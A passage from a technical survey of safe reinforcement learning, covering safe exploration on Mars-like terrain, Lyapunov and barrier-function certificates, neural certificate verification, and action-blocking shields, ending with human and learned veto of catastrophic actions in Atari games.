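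R(S) = R_safe(S) ∩ R_reach(S) ∩ R̄_ret(R_safe(S), S).

During a run the learner does not know f, so it uses the lower confidence bound instead of f(s′) − ε.

A map of six states shows what each test removes. A rover starts at A and can drive between A and B in both directions, from B to C, and from C to A. From B it can also descend into a crater, D, which has no exit. It can also drive from C to E, from E to F, and from F to A. The measurements so far certify every state except E as safe, and E is in fact unsafe.

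| Rule | States admitted |
|---|---|
| Certified safe | A, B, C, D, F |
| Certified safe and reachable through certified states | A, B, C, D |
| Certified safe, reachable and with a certified way back | A, B, C |

F is excluded because the only way to it leads through E, and D because the rover could not leave it. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference where the paper appeared, asked why a learner needs a way back if it is always in a safe state. At D, the rover would be safe but could never explore anything else. If it could not stand still there and its only action led to an uncertified state, it would soon have to take that action.

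SafeMDP picks the state with the widest confidence interval among those that could enlarge the safe set, takes the shortest certified path there, and measures it. Such a path always exists because every new state must have a certified path back to the earlier ones, and certified states stay certified.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state on the learner's path has a safety value of at least h. With the same probability, the learner explores everything it can safely reach, to within ε, after a finite number of measurements. The theorem needs the same assumptions as SafeOpt, which are a valid L, a known bound on the RKHS norm, bounded noise and a safe seed set. It also requires that transitions are known and deterministic, and that the learner can travel from any state in the seed set to any other without leaving the set. A seed set with only one state meets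 this last condition if the learner can stay there.

Turchetta and his co-authors tested SafeMDP in simulation on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain, with a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the team set the safety threshold at 25. Descents always counted as safe, so only the return condition kept the rover out of the crater. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach. Without the return condition, the rover quickly got stuck. Without the safety threshold, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb.

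These results show that the rover needed both conditions, but they do not test the theorem's guarantee. The researchers fixed β at 2, aiming for safety in each iteration instead of over the whole run. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration, and a real rover could not risk failed attempts during tuning. They describe Moldovan and Abbeel's method as computationally demanding, but two of the NIPS reviewers complained that they had not compared the two methods in experiments.

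### Learning only what a goal requires

SafeMDP explores everything it can safely reach, even if the rover only needs to get to one place. GoOSE, the algorithm that follows an optimizer's suggestions, explores only as far as its goal requires. It keeps a pessimistic set of states, which pass all three tests under the lower confidence bounds, and the learner may visit only these. It also keeps an optimistic set of states, which would pass if the safety values equaled their upper confidence bounds minus the accuracy ε.

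The goal must be in the optimistic set. If it is not yet in the pessimistic set, GoOSE looks for an efficient route to it through the optimistic set and takes measurements that could show that states along that route are safe.

On the six-state map, if the rover's goal is C, GoOSE can send it there without learning anything about E. SafeMDP would keep measuring at C as long as a good result might still certify E. If the goal is F, GoOSE also has to investigate E, and it gives up on F once it has ruled E out. It rejects D immediately because D has no exit, and no safety measurement could change that.

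Turchetta and colleagues compared the algorithms on 800 random grids and on 64 journeys across 16 maps of Mars. To find a first safe path to the goal, GoOSE needed 40 per cent as many measurements as SafeMDP on the random grids and 30 per cent as many on Mars. Its exploration cost on Mars was 12.7 per cent of SafeMDP's. An earlier method, SEO, reduced that cost to 0.7 per cent of SafeMDP's, but it needed about five times as much computing time per iteration as SafeMDP and could not guarantee finding a path where one existed.

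In both tests, however, the safety of a move did not depend on its direction, so the rover could always go back the way it had come. The tests showed the saving in measurements but included no one-way descents. GoOSE has the same worst-case bound as SafeMDP, because a difficult goal may require exploring everything.

### When the learner does not know where an action leads

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, remove the assumption that the learner knows the transitions. They assume instead that similar actions from similar states have similar results. If action a′ led from s′ to s″, then action a from s must end within

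Lₛ · d(s, s′) + Lₐ · d(a, a′)

of s″, where Lₛ and Lₐ are Lipschitz constants for states and actions. A state is safe if the learner has an action there whose possible results all lie in the safe set.

In one simulation, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm within 3 units of the centre and gets muddier further out, until the robot cannot move at all beyond 9 units. The seed set is the firm ground. A jump of 3 units back from position 3 is known to land at 0. Position 4 is one unit away and Lₛ is 3, so the same jump from there must land within 3 units of 0. All of that ground is firm, so the robot can certify a way back from position 4 before going there. A robot that jumped at random got stuck in the mud after a few actions.

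This guarantee involves no probability, but it requires valid constants and deterministic movement. Both of the paper's simulations were one-dimensional, and the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### One-way steps worth taking

A learner that must always keep a way back will never take a one-way step, even a good one. In the hall with two doors, neither room has an exit, so the learner stays in the hall and earns 0.5 per step. This is reasonable while it does not know which door leads to the better room. But even if it knew, the return rule would still keep it in the hall, where it would earn 500 less over a thousand steps than in the better room.

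Lowering Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level does not fix this, because their definition treats every failure to return the same, however good the new place is. A level low enough to allow the good room would also allow an equally likely descent into a crater.

The rover's landing on Mars was a one-way step that engineers judged worth taking. A designer can allow such a step by choosing a new home where it ends, but someone must then know a seed set there from which the learner can safely explore. Near the end of a mission, the designer might also drop the return condition and send the rover into the crater, because little would be lost if it could not return.

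A weaker condition requires only that the learner can stay safe indefinitely, whether or not it can return. This would allow the learner to enter the good room, but also to descend to the crater floor if the rover could remain safe there. The condition suits a machine for which breaking is much worse than getting stuck. A designer with a full model of the system can compute the region where the condition holds.

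## Lyapunov and barrier functions: proving that the system stays in bounds

A drone in flight cannot stop after each move, as a rover can, while the learner checks for a way back. Its position and speed also vary continuously, so nobody can list its states and check a path from each one. Control engineers instead look for a function that assigns a number to every state, and they show that this number obeys a simple rule at each step. They can then use the rule to prove that the system stays in bounds forever, without working out its path.

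### A ball in a bowl

A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction. If it starts with too little energy to reach the rim, it can never get out, whichever way it rolls, and it comes to rest at the bottom.

A Lyapunov function V generalizes this energy. It is zero at a goal state and positive everywhere else. For a number c, the level set contains all states x with V(x) ≤ c. Let f(x, π(x)) be the state that follows x under the policy π. If

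V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x)

for every state in the level set except the goal, the system never leaves the level set. The next state has a lower V than the current one, so its V is also below c, and the same argument applies to every later step. If f is Lipschitz continuous, the system also converges to the goal. The region of attraction of a policy consists of all the states from which the policy brings the system to the goal. A level set that meets the condition lies inside this region, which may be larger.

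Suppose a controller changes a drone's deviation x from its target to 0.5x + 0.5x³ at each step. With V(x) = x², V falls whenever x is between −1 and 1. A deviation of 0.9 shrinks to 0.81, 0.68 and 0.49, while a deviation of 1.1 grows to 1.22 and 1.51. The level set V(x) ≤ c with c = 0.81 contains all deviations up to 0.9, so a drone that starts there stays there. This proves the drone is safe only if the level set contains nothing dangerous. If there is a wall at 0.7, the designer has to choose a c below 0.49.

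### Enlarging the certified region

The proof requires knowing where each state leads. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) shows how a learner can use the proof with only an approximate model of the system. A Gaussian process learns the model's error from measurements, so each prediction of the next state has an error bar βσ. If V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, an error within that bar can raise the next value of V by at most L_V · βσ above its predicted value.

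The learner cannot test infinitely many states, so it tests the points of a grid. If every state is within a distance τ of some grid point, the test at a grid point x is

V(predicted next state) + L_V · βσ(x) < V(x) − L_Δ · τ,

where L_Δ limits how fast the change in V can vary from one state to another. The last term makes the test strict enough to cover the states between grid points.

In the example, L_V is 2 and L_Δ is 6 for deviations up to 1. With τ = 0.01, V must fall by more than 0.06 at each grid point. At a deviation of 0.9, V is 0.81, so the next value must be below 0.75. The predicted next value is 0.66. An error bar of 0.02 raises this to 0.70, which passes, but an error bar of 0.05 raises it to 0.76, which fails. At deviations below about 0.3, the test fails even with a perfect model, because V is too small to fall by 0.06. The learner therefore has to start with a policy already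 known to be stable close to the goal.

After each measurement, the learner adjusts its policy and finds the largest c for which every grid point in the level set passes. The policy can bring the system back from any state in that level set, so the learner can experiment there, even with actions that raise V, if they lead with high probability to another state in the set. At a deviation of 0.3, for example, the learner may try an action that it expects to increase the deviation to 0.8, with an error bar of 0.05. The action may be unlike any it has tried, as long as the learner is sure enough of where it leads.

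The learner chooses the permitted experiment with the most uncertain outcome. The new measurement narrows the error bars, so more grid points pass the test and the certified level set can grow. Unlike SafeOpt, this method does not require the system to be reset between experiments.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the certified level set always lies inside the true region of attraction, no experiment takes the system out of that region, and the learner eventually certifies at least as large a level set as a comparison learner that knows the next value of V to within ε.

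The assumptions are demanding. The dynamics must be deterministic, which rules out random disturbances such as gusts of wind, and the learner must observe the full state. The designer must supply the Lyapunov function, the initial policy and valid Lipschitz constants. The measurement noise must be sub-Gaussian with a known size. The model's error must have an RKHS norm below a known bound B, and B is as hard to derive here as it is for SafeOpt. The result about exploration also assumes that the learner can steer the system to any state in the level set.

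Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version, without the exploration guarantee, on a simulated pendulum. A motor had to keep the pendulum upright but was too weak to bring it back once it leaned past a certain angle. The approximate model used too low a mass and left out friction, and the policy was a small neural network. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen.

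They fixed β at 2 because the theoretical error bars were too wide. With B = 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.4, an information term of 5 and δ at 5 per cent, the theorem would require a β of 5.8. With β at 2, V is likely to fall at each state considered separately, but the proof requires V to fall at every state in the level set. As with SafeOpt, the grid limits the method to systems with few variables, such as the two-variable pendulum.

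### Turning one limit into a rule for every state

A limit on expected total cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process, is hard to respect while learning because the learner knows an episode's total only at the end. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a Lyapunov function to turn the limit d into a condition at each state. Their function L(x) is an allowance for the cost the learner may still expect to incur from state x onwards. It is at most d at the start and zero at the end. A policy is acceptable if, at every state,

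cost(x) + E[L(next state)] ≤ L(x).

At each state, the cost plus the expected allowance at the next state must not exceed the current allowance. Summing these conditions over an episode shows that the expected total cost is at most L(start), which is at most d.

To build L, the learner needs a baseline policy that already meets the limit. L(x) is the baseline's expected future cost from x, plus a small extra amount for each step the baseline would still take. Suppose the baseline drives through 2 obstacles per trip on average, the limit is 5 and a trip takes 30 steps. The 3 unused units, spread over the trip, allow an extra 0.1 per step. At each state, the new policy may choose actions that use up to 0.1 more of the allowance, on average, than the baseline's choice. If a shortcut would use 0.5 more, the policy may take it with probability at most 0.2.

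The new policy then becomes the baseline, and the learner recalculates L. If the system is finite and the learner knows its transition probabilities and costs, each new policy meets the limit and performs at least as well as the one before. The sequence may end before reaching the best policy. Chow and colleagues prove that a suitably constructed L allows the best policy if the baseline is close enough to it, but it is difficult to check whether a given baseline is close enough.

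For a catastrophe, the designer could set d to zero. The unused allowance is then zero too, but the learner may still take any action that leads only to states from which the baseline is certain to avoid all cost. Exploration methods for CMDPs that mix a safe policy with an untested one cannot do this, because they need slack below the limit. The learner can do it here because it knows the transition probabilities, and so knows in advance where an untested action can lead.

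Chow and his co-authors tested the method on a 25 × 25 grid, where a vehicle had to reach a destination and incurred a cost of 1 for each step it spent on an obstacle. In 5 per cent of moves it went to a random neighbouring square. With known transition probabilities and a limit of 5 on the expected total cost, the method found policies that met the limit and performed well, however many obstacles there were. A simpler method divided the limit equally over the longest possible trip of 200 steps, allowing an expected cost of 0.025 per step, and its policies were safe but hardly better than the baseline. Policies from the Lagrangian method began to exceed the limit as the number of obstacles grew.

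The guarantee becomes weaker when neural networks have to estimate L from experience. The 2018 paper's claim of safety during training assumes that the networks' errors are small. Its learning experiments also started from a random policy instead of a safe one, so the learner first had to find a safe policy. The researchers report that once it had, all later policies stayed safe.

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to robots with continuous actions. One version averages the conditions over the states the robot visited, so exceeding the limit at one state can be offset by staying below it at another. With a few approximations, this becomes nearly the same constraint as in Constrained Policy Optimization. Another version corrects each action separately. If the proposed action would use too much of the allowance,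 a final layer of the network changes it by the smallest amount that brings the estimated use back within bounds.

In simulated locomotion tasks, both Lyapunov versions soon brought the cost below the limit, while the Lagrangian method kept swinging above and below it. In a harder simulated navigation task, the robot could touch obstacles but had to limit the total energy of its collisions. Every method, including both Lyapunov versions, ended above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, randomness and an overly strict limit.

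They then put one of the trained policies on a real Fetch robot, which drove 500 metres through an office in 60 runs. They report that it reliably avoided walls and people but wobbled in a way it hadn't in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. Even if none of the 60 runs included a serious collision, the true rate of serious collisions could still be as high as about 5 per cent per run.

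### Using up a fraction of the margin

A Lyapunov function of the first kind, with its single goal state, is too restrictive for a delivery robot that should be able to go anywhere except into a wall. A control barrier function b only keeps the system inside a safe region. It is zero or positive in that region and negative outside it, so b is the safety margin for a threshold of zero. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the usual condition for a system that moves in steps. In every safe state, at least one available action must satisfy

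b(next state) ≥ (1 − η) · b(state),

where η is above 0 and at most 1. The controller may use only such actions, so each step can use up at most a fraction η of the remaining margin.

With η = 0.2 and a margin of 10, the margin must be at least 8 after one step, 6.4 after two and 5.12 after three. After k steps it is at least 10 · 0.8ᵏ, which approaches zero but never falls below it. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves safety with this calculation. A smaller η makes the system approach the edge more slowly, while η = 1 allows it to use the whole margin in one step. The margins shrink as they did in the search for better gains, but here each step is a fraction of a second of the system's motion.

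The safe region must contain only states from which the system can stay safe. A car's distance from a wall is therefore not a valid barrier function. When the car is 10 metres from the wall and approaching at 20 metres per second, the distance is positive, but no action can prevent a crash. If the brakes reduce the speed by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. The designer can subtract this braking distance from the distance to the wall, so that a car 50 metres away at that speed has a margin of 10 metres.

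A learner can propose any action if the controller then picks the closest action that meets the barrier condition. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, combine a barrier function with a Lyapunov function in this way, so that the system moves toward a goal while staying in the safe region. For many continuous-time systems, the controller can calculate the action quickly. In discrete time this is generally a harder, nonconvex problem, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), so the controller may not find the best permitted action in time.

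The controller has to predict the next state, and an error in its model can use up margin that the rule was supposed to protect. Suppose the true margin after each step may be up to 0.5 lower than the prediction. If the controller uses all the margin the rule allows, and the error is as bad as possible every time, the margins are:

| Steps taken | Exact model | Error of 0.5 per step |
|---|---|---|
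| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5.12 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 3.28 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.68 | −0.4 |
| very many | 0 | −2.5 |

The system becomes unsafe at the eighth step. The final value is the error divided by η, which is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the designer needs a buffer of that size. Applying the rule to b − 2.5 instead of b keeps the true margin at or above zero. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) derives this bound for a controller that works with a simplified model. For that controller, the error in b is at most the model's error in the next state multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of b.

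A smaller η requires a larger buffer, because the rule corrects past errors more slowly and more of them add up. With η = 0.1, the buffer would be 5. If the error has no upper limit, as with normally distributed disturbances, no finite buffer is enough.

A controller that acts at intervals also needs to allow for what happens in between. If a car's controller acts ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between updates at 20 metres per second. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) bounds how much the barrier condition can change during an interval and tightens the condition by that amount, so that the system also stays safe between updates.

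### Finding a function that nobody can write down

For mechanical systems, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest trying the total energy as a Lyapunov function. Reinforcement learning can supply another candidate. If every step away from the goal has a positive cost r, the total future cost v satisfies

v(next state) = v(state) − r,

so v falls at every step, and many learners estimate v anyway. Discounting can spoil this. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state with v = 50 and r = 0.2 leads to a state with v = 50.3, which is higher. The estimate may also contain errors, so the learner still has to test whether v falls.

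If the system's equations are polynomials, engineers can use sum-of-squares methods to search for a polynomial Lyapunov or barrier function. For other systems, they can train a neural network to be the function, penalizing it at sampled states where it breaks the required conditions. Meeting the conditions at a million sampled states does not prove that the function meets them in between, so a separate program, called a verifier, has to check the rest.

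Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how one widely used verifier works. To prove that a quantity, such as the amount by which V falls, is positive throughout a box of states, the verifier calculates a linear function that never exceeds that quantity in the box. If the linear function is positive everywhere in the box, the proof for that box is complete. Otherwise the verifier splits the box and tries again on the smaller pieces, where a linear function usually fits better.

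The ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The straight line that bounds the ReLU from above is too high by up to 0.5 for inputs between −1 and 1, but by at most 0.05 for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. If all the inputs in a box have the same sign, the bound is exact.

The verifier also searches for counterexamples, which are states that break the condition. It can report that a certificate is valid, that it is invalid, or that time ran out before it could decide. When a mistake would be catastrophic, an undecided certificate has to count as invalid. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the designer can add it to the training data and retrain the function, and nothing is damaged because the failure happened only on a computer.

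Requiring V to fall everywhere in a box is stricter than necessary, because the system never visits the parts outside the level set. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) reports that under this stricter condition, a search could always find counterexamples during training for a simulated quadrotor. The newer test accepts a state if its V is above the level c, or if V falls and the next state stays in the box.

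With the newer condition, the researchers verified a neural controller for this quadrotor, which moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables: two for position, one for tilt, and their rates of change. They also say their certificate for a version that senses its surroundings with only six lidar beams is the first formal neural certificate for that system. The models then became a benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, which gave verification programs 100 or 200 seconds to check random parts of the original region.

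A drone flying in three dimensions has twelve state variables, which makes verification much harder. Halving a box three times along every dimension gives about 262,000 smaller boxes with six variables and 69 billion with twelve. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe reduces the work by splitting only undecided boxes, preferably along the dimension that affects the bound most, and it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Shi and Li (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, also calculate these bounds during training to make the finished function easier to verify. They report faster verification and larger certified regions.

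Two papers from 2025 show similar progress and limits. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* reports verifying larger networks than the best methods based on SMT solvers, which are general programs that decide whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* deals with systems that have random disturbances. Its neural certificates covered a larger region than a sum-of-squares certificate, but the paper says that high-dimensional systems remain a significant challenge because generating training data and verifying the result both need much more computation.

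A verified certificate covers every state in its region, including those no test flight has reached, so it can support a much stronger claim than a series of flights without a crash. But the proof applies only to the equations given to the verifier. For it to cover the real machine, the designer has to include a limit on the model's error and on outside disturbances. Under a condition given by Li and colleagues, if V would otherwise fall by at least a fraction κ at each step, and disturbances can add at most e to it, the system stays in the level set V ≤ c as long as c is at least e/κ. With κ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, c must be at least 2.5. The verifier can check that V behaves as required for every disturbance within the limit, but someone who knows the machine has to supply the limit.

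## Shields: blocking unsafe actions before they are taken

Someone has to find a Lyapunov or barrier function before it can be used. If a system, or a coarse model of it, has finitely many states, a computer can work out the safe region directly. A shield checks each action the learner proposes against this region and replaces any action that could lead out of it. Barrier functions can filter actions in the same way, but a shield can also enforce rules about the order and timing of events, such as keeping a valve open for at least three seconds.

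### The last chance to brake

Suppose a vehicle drives along a row of cells towards a cliff. At each step it changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves forward that many cells. If it brakes from speed v, it moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on, so stopping takes

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

cells. From speed 4, that is 6 cells. If the vehicle is 7 cells from the cliff, it can stop with one cell to spare. If it is 6 cells away, it will go over the edge by its third step, even if it brakes all the way. At that moment it is undamaged and still on firm ground, so nothing visible shows that it is lost.

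A rule that only blocked the final step over the edge would be useless. By then the vehicle is one cell from the cliff at speed 2, and even braking takes it over. A shield has to block the earlier action that would bring the vehicle into a hopeless state. At speed 4, it permits these actions:

| Distance to the cliff | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| 6 cells or fewer | none is safe |
| 7 to 10 cells | brake |
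| 11 to 15 cells | brake or keep the speed |
| 16 cells or more | brake, keep the speed or accelerate |

The computer finds these limits by working backwards from the cliff. It first crosses out every state in which all actions lead over the edge. Then it crosses out every state in which all actions lead over the edge or to a crossed-out state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to cross out. For speed 4, the first round crosses out distances of up to 3 cells, the second adds 4 and 5, and the third adds 6.

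The shield's safety guarantee does not depend on the learner's policy. A shielded learner may switch to completely different behaviour between trials, as long as each action keeps it in the safe region, whereas SafeOpt limits how far each query may be from one already certified as safe.

### A game against the environment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The learner opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy, but it does not know how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear.

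The designer writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The formula G(level < 100) forbids an overflow, and

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps.

The designer also supplies an abstract model of how the environment can respond. For the tank, between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The model does not need probabilities or anything about energy use. It can be coarse, but it has to include everything the real system might do.

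An algorithm combines the rule and the model into a game between two players. The environment chooses the next observation from those the model allows, and the system chooses the action. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The winning region contains all states from which the system can always avoid breaking the rule, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is in the winning region.

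The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none out.

Alshiekh and his co-authors prove that the learner never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, if the environment behaves as the model allows. The shield always leaves at least one action available. It interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then lead to a violation whatever the learner did next. In the hall with two doors, a model that reflects what the learner knows must allow for either door being the bad one, so a shield against the bad room would block both.

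### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose freely and changes the action only if it is unsafe. At speed 4 and 7 cells from the cliff, the preemptive shield would offer only braking. The post-posed shield would let the learner propose accelerating, then replace that action with braking.

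A post-posed shield can protect a finished policy that was trained without it. If the shield is used during training, the designer has to decide how the learner should learn from an action that the shield replaces. The learner can record a penalty for the unsafe action it proposed, or it can credit that action with the reward the replacement earned. With the second option, it may learn to always accelerate towards a cliff and rely on the shield to brake. A penalty makes this less likely but does not rule it out, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

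Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings:

- In two small grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting walls. One grid also contained bombs on which it could stay for at most two steps, and the other a moving opponent. Only unshielded learners received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.
- A car had to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, and with one it never crashed.
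- In the video game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and could not surface early without having rescued a diver. The shield prevented all violations and did not change the score.
- In the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

Building each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took at most two seconds. These results show that a shield doesn't have to slow learning and can speed it up by preventing pointless failures. They provide little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong, because the grid worlds used exact models and the *Seaquest* shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the learner saw only the screen.

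### When the model is wrong

Suppose the vehicle's brakes take effect one step late, but in the model they work immediately. At speed 4 and 11 cells from the cliff, the shield lets the vehicle keep its speed, because it will then be 7 cells away and still able to stop. At 7 cells, the shield applies the brakes, but the vehicle moves 4 more cells before it starts to slow down. That leaves it 3 cells from the cliff when it needs 6 to stop.

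The fatal error came at 11 cells, where the shield should have ordered braking because stopping from speed 4 takes 10 cells with the delay. The designer could have allowed for this by letting the environment player delay the brakes once. But if the model let the brakes fail at every step, no distance would be enough and the shield could never permit the vehicle to move. A shield's model therefore has to include the failures that can happen in practice, but not so many that the shield can't permit any useful action.

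Alshiekh's construction guarantees safety only in environments that fit the model, so if the environment does something the model excludes, the game counts as won for the system. From then on, the shield permits every action. In the example, the first late response of the brakes would switch off the protection just when the vehicle needed it. If a system could suffer a catastrophe, the designer should add a separate response to behavior the model excludes, such as an emergency stop.

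### Accepting some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If every action carries a small risk, no action passes. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. They calculate an action's risk as the probability of a later violation if the learner takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits action a if

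δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action.

Here δ sets how strict the shield is, and is not a failure probability. With δ = 1, the shield permits only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it also permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest, so the limit is 2 per cent when the safest action has a risk of 1 per cent, and 40 per cent when it has a risk of 20 per cent. The safest action always passes the test, so the learner always has at least one permitted action.

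They tried this on the game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They used games in small mazes to learn how the ghosts move, and calculated risks over the next ten steps. The table shows the share of games won during 300 training episodes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Won without a shield | Won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
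| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield helped the learner a lot, but the ghosts still caught Pac-Man in 16 per cent of the easiest games. With three or four ghosts, a ten-step forecast was too short to keep them from surrounding him. By the time the forecast showed the danger, he could already be unable to escape. A fast vehicle has the same problem if its shield looks only a few cells ahead.

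Jansen and colleagues also suggest loosening the shield temporarily if the learner stops making progress. This is reasonable in a game, but lack of progress does not justify more risk when a mistake cannot be undone.

The test compares only the risks still ahead, so it doesn't limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a route with two optional shortcuts and an unavoidable crossing at the end, each with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. At either shortcut, the risk ahead is 19 per cent if the learner takes it and 10 per cent if it doesn't, assuming it plays safe afterwards, so a shield with δ = 0.5 permits both. A learner that takes both has a total risk of 27.1 per cent, even if the designer wanted at most 20 per cent.

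They also prove that no shield can both enforce such a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin toss sends a vehicle down one of two roads, each road has a shortcut that is certain to destroy it, and the limit is a 50 per cent risk of destruction. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one road meets the limit, but a policy that takes it on both is certain to destroy the vehicle. The shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the other road. If it permits both shortcuts, it allows the fatal policy, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with an acceptable policy. This conflict disappears when the limit is zero.

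Heck and colleagues propose shields that gradually permit more choices while staying within the limit. One starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices that the learner tried to make, provided that the worst policy it would then permit still meets the limit. It has to wait until the episode ends because adding choices during an episode could permit unsafe policies.

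In a simulated power-management task with a risk limit of 1 per cent, a variant of Jansen's shield that compares differences in risk let a greedy agent run a risk of 47.9 per cent. The new shield held the risk to about 1 per cent. In a drone delivery task with a risk limit of 20 per cent, the new shield permitted 54 per cent of the agent's choices, while a classical shield permitted 21 per cent. But with the new shield, the drone had a 16 per cent chance of crashing in each episode. The method also requires the true transition probabilities, which a designer seldom has.

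### Learning the model

If the probabilities are unknown, a learner can estimate them from data, but a shield that relies on these estimates may permit unsafe actions. Suppose an action destroys the system 10 per cent of the time. If the action is tried 20 times in a simulator, there is a 12 per cent chance that every trial goes well. The estimated risk is then zero, and the shield permits the action.

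*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a confidence interval and assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals. After 20 clean trials, a 95 per cent interval for the risk reaches up to 16.8 per cent. After 1,000, it reaches only 0.37 per cent, so the shield can permit more. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits meets the limit on total risk. The designer chooses how likely it is that they all do, and the experiments used 95 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent chance that at least one interval is wrong has to be added to the risk the limit allows.

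Even a very large sample cannot prove that a disastrous result is impossible. The designer therefore has to know either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability for any transition that can. If the minimum is 1 per cent, enough trials without a disaster can rule one out at the chosen confidence level. But a disaster with a probability of one in 10,000 would violate the assumption, and the shield might not block the action that causes it.

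They compared the methods on variants of three simulated tasks, including Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples of every action in every state. Shields built as if the estimates were exact often broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The new shields stayed within the limit, but with too few samples the intervals were too wide to build a shield. The safety test was small, with 15 episodes per setting in each of three runs. Even if all 45 episodes passed without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, so the case for the method rests mainly on the proof.

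The samples have to include the dangerous actions too, so they must come from a simulator or earlier runs. If the simulator is wrong, the intervals will narrow around the wrong values. *Dynamic shielding*, which Heck and colleagues describe as learning an approximate safety model while the policy trains, does not need a complete model beforehand. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds its shield by solving the same kind of safety game on such a model. But the shield cannot account for a danger that the learned model does not yet contain.

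A learner may also not know which state it is in. The shield then has to track all the states that fit the observations and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. If fog hides the exact distance to the cliff and the vehicle could be anywhere from 10 to 14 cells away, the shield has to assume it is 10. The number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of states, since 10 indistinguishable states can form 1,023 sets and 20 can form about a million. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits this growth by building the shield from smaller, connected shields that each cover part of the problem. The method still needs a partial model that includes every transition the real system could make.

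### A person with a veto

If nobody can write down the rule or the model, a person can watch the learner and stop it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). They defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*.

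For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the learner received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and set it to block too much rather than too little. The Blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

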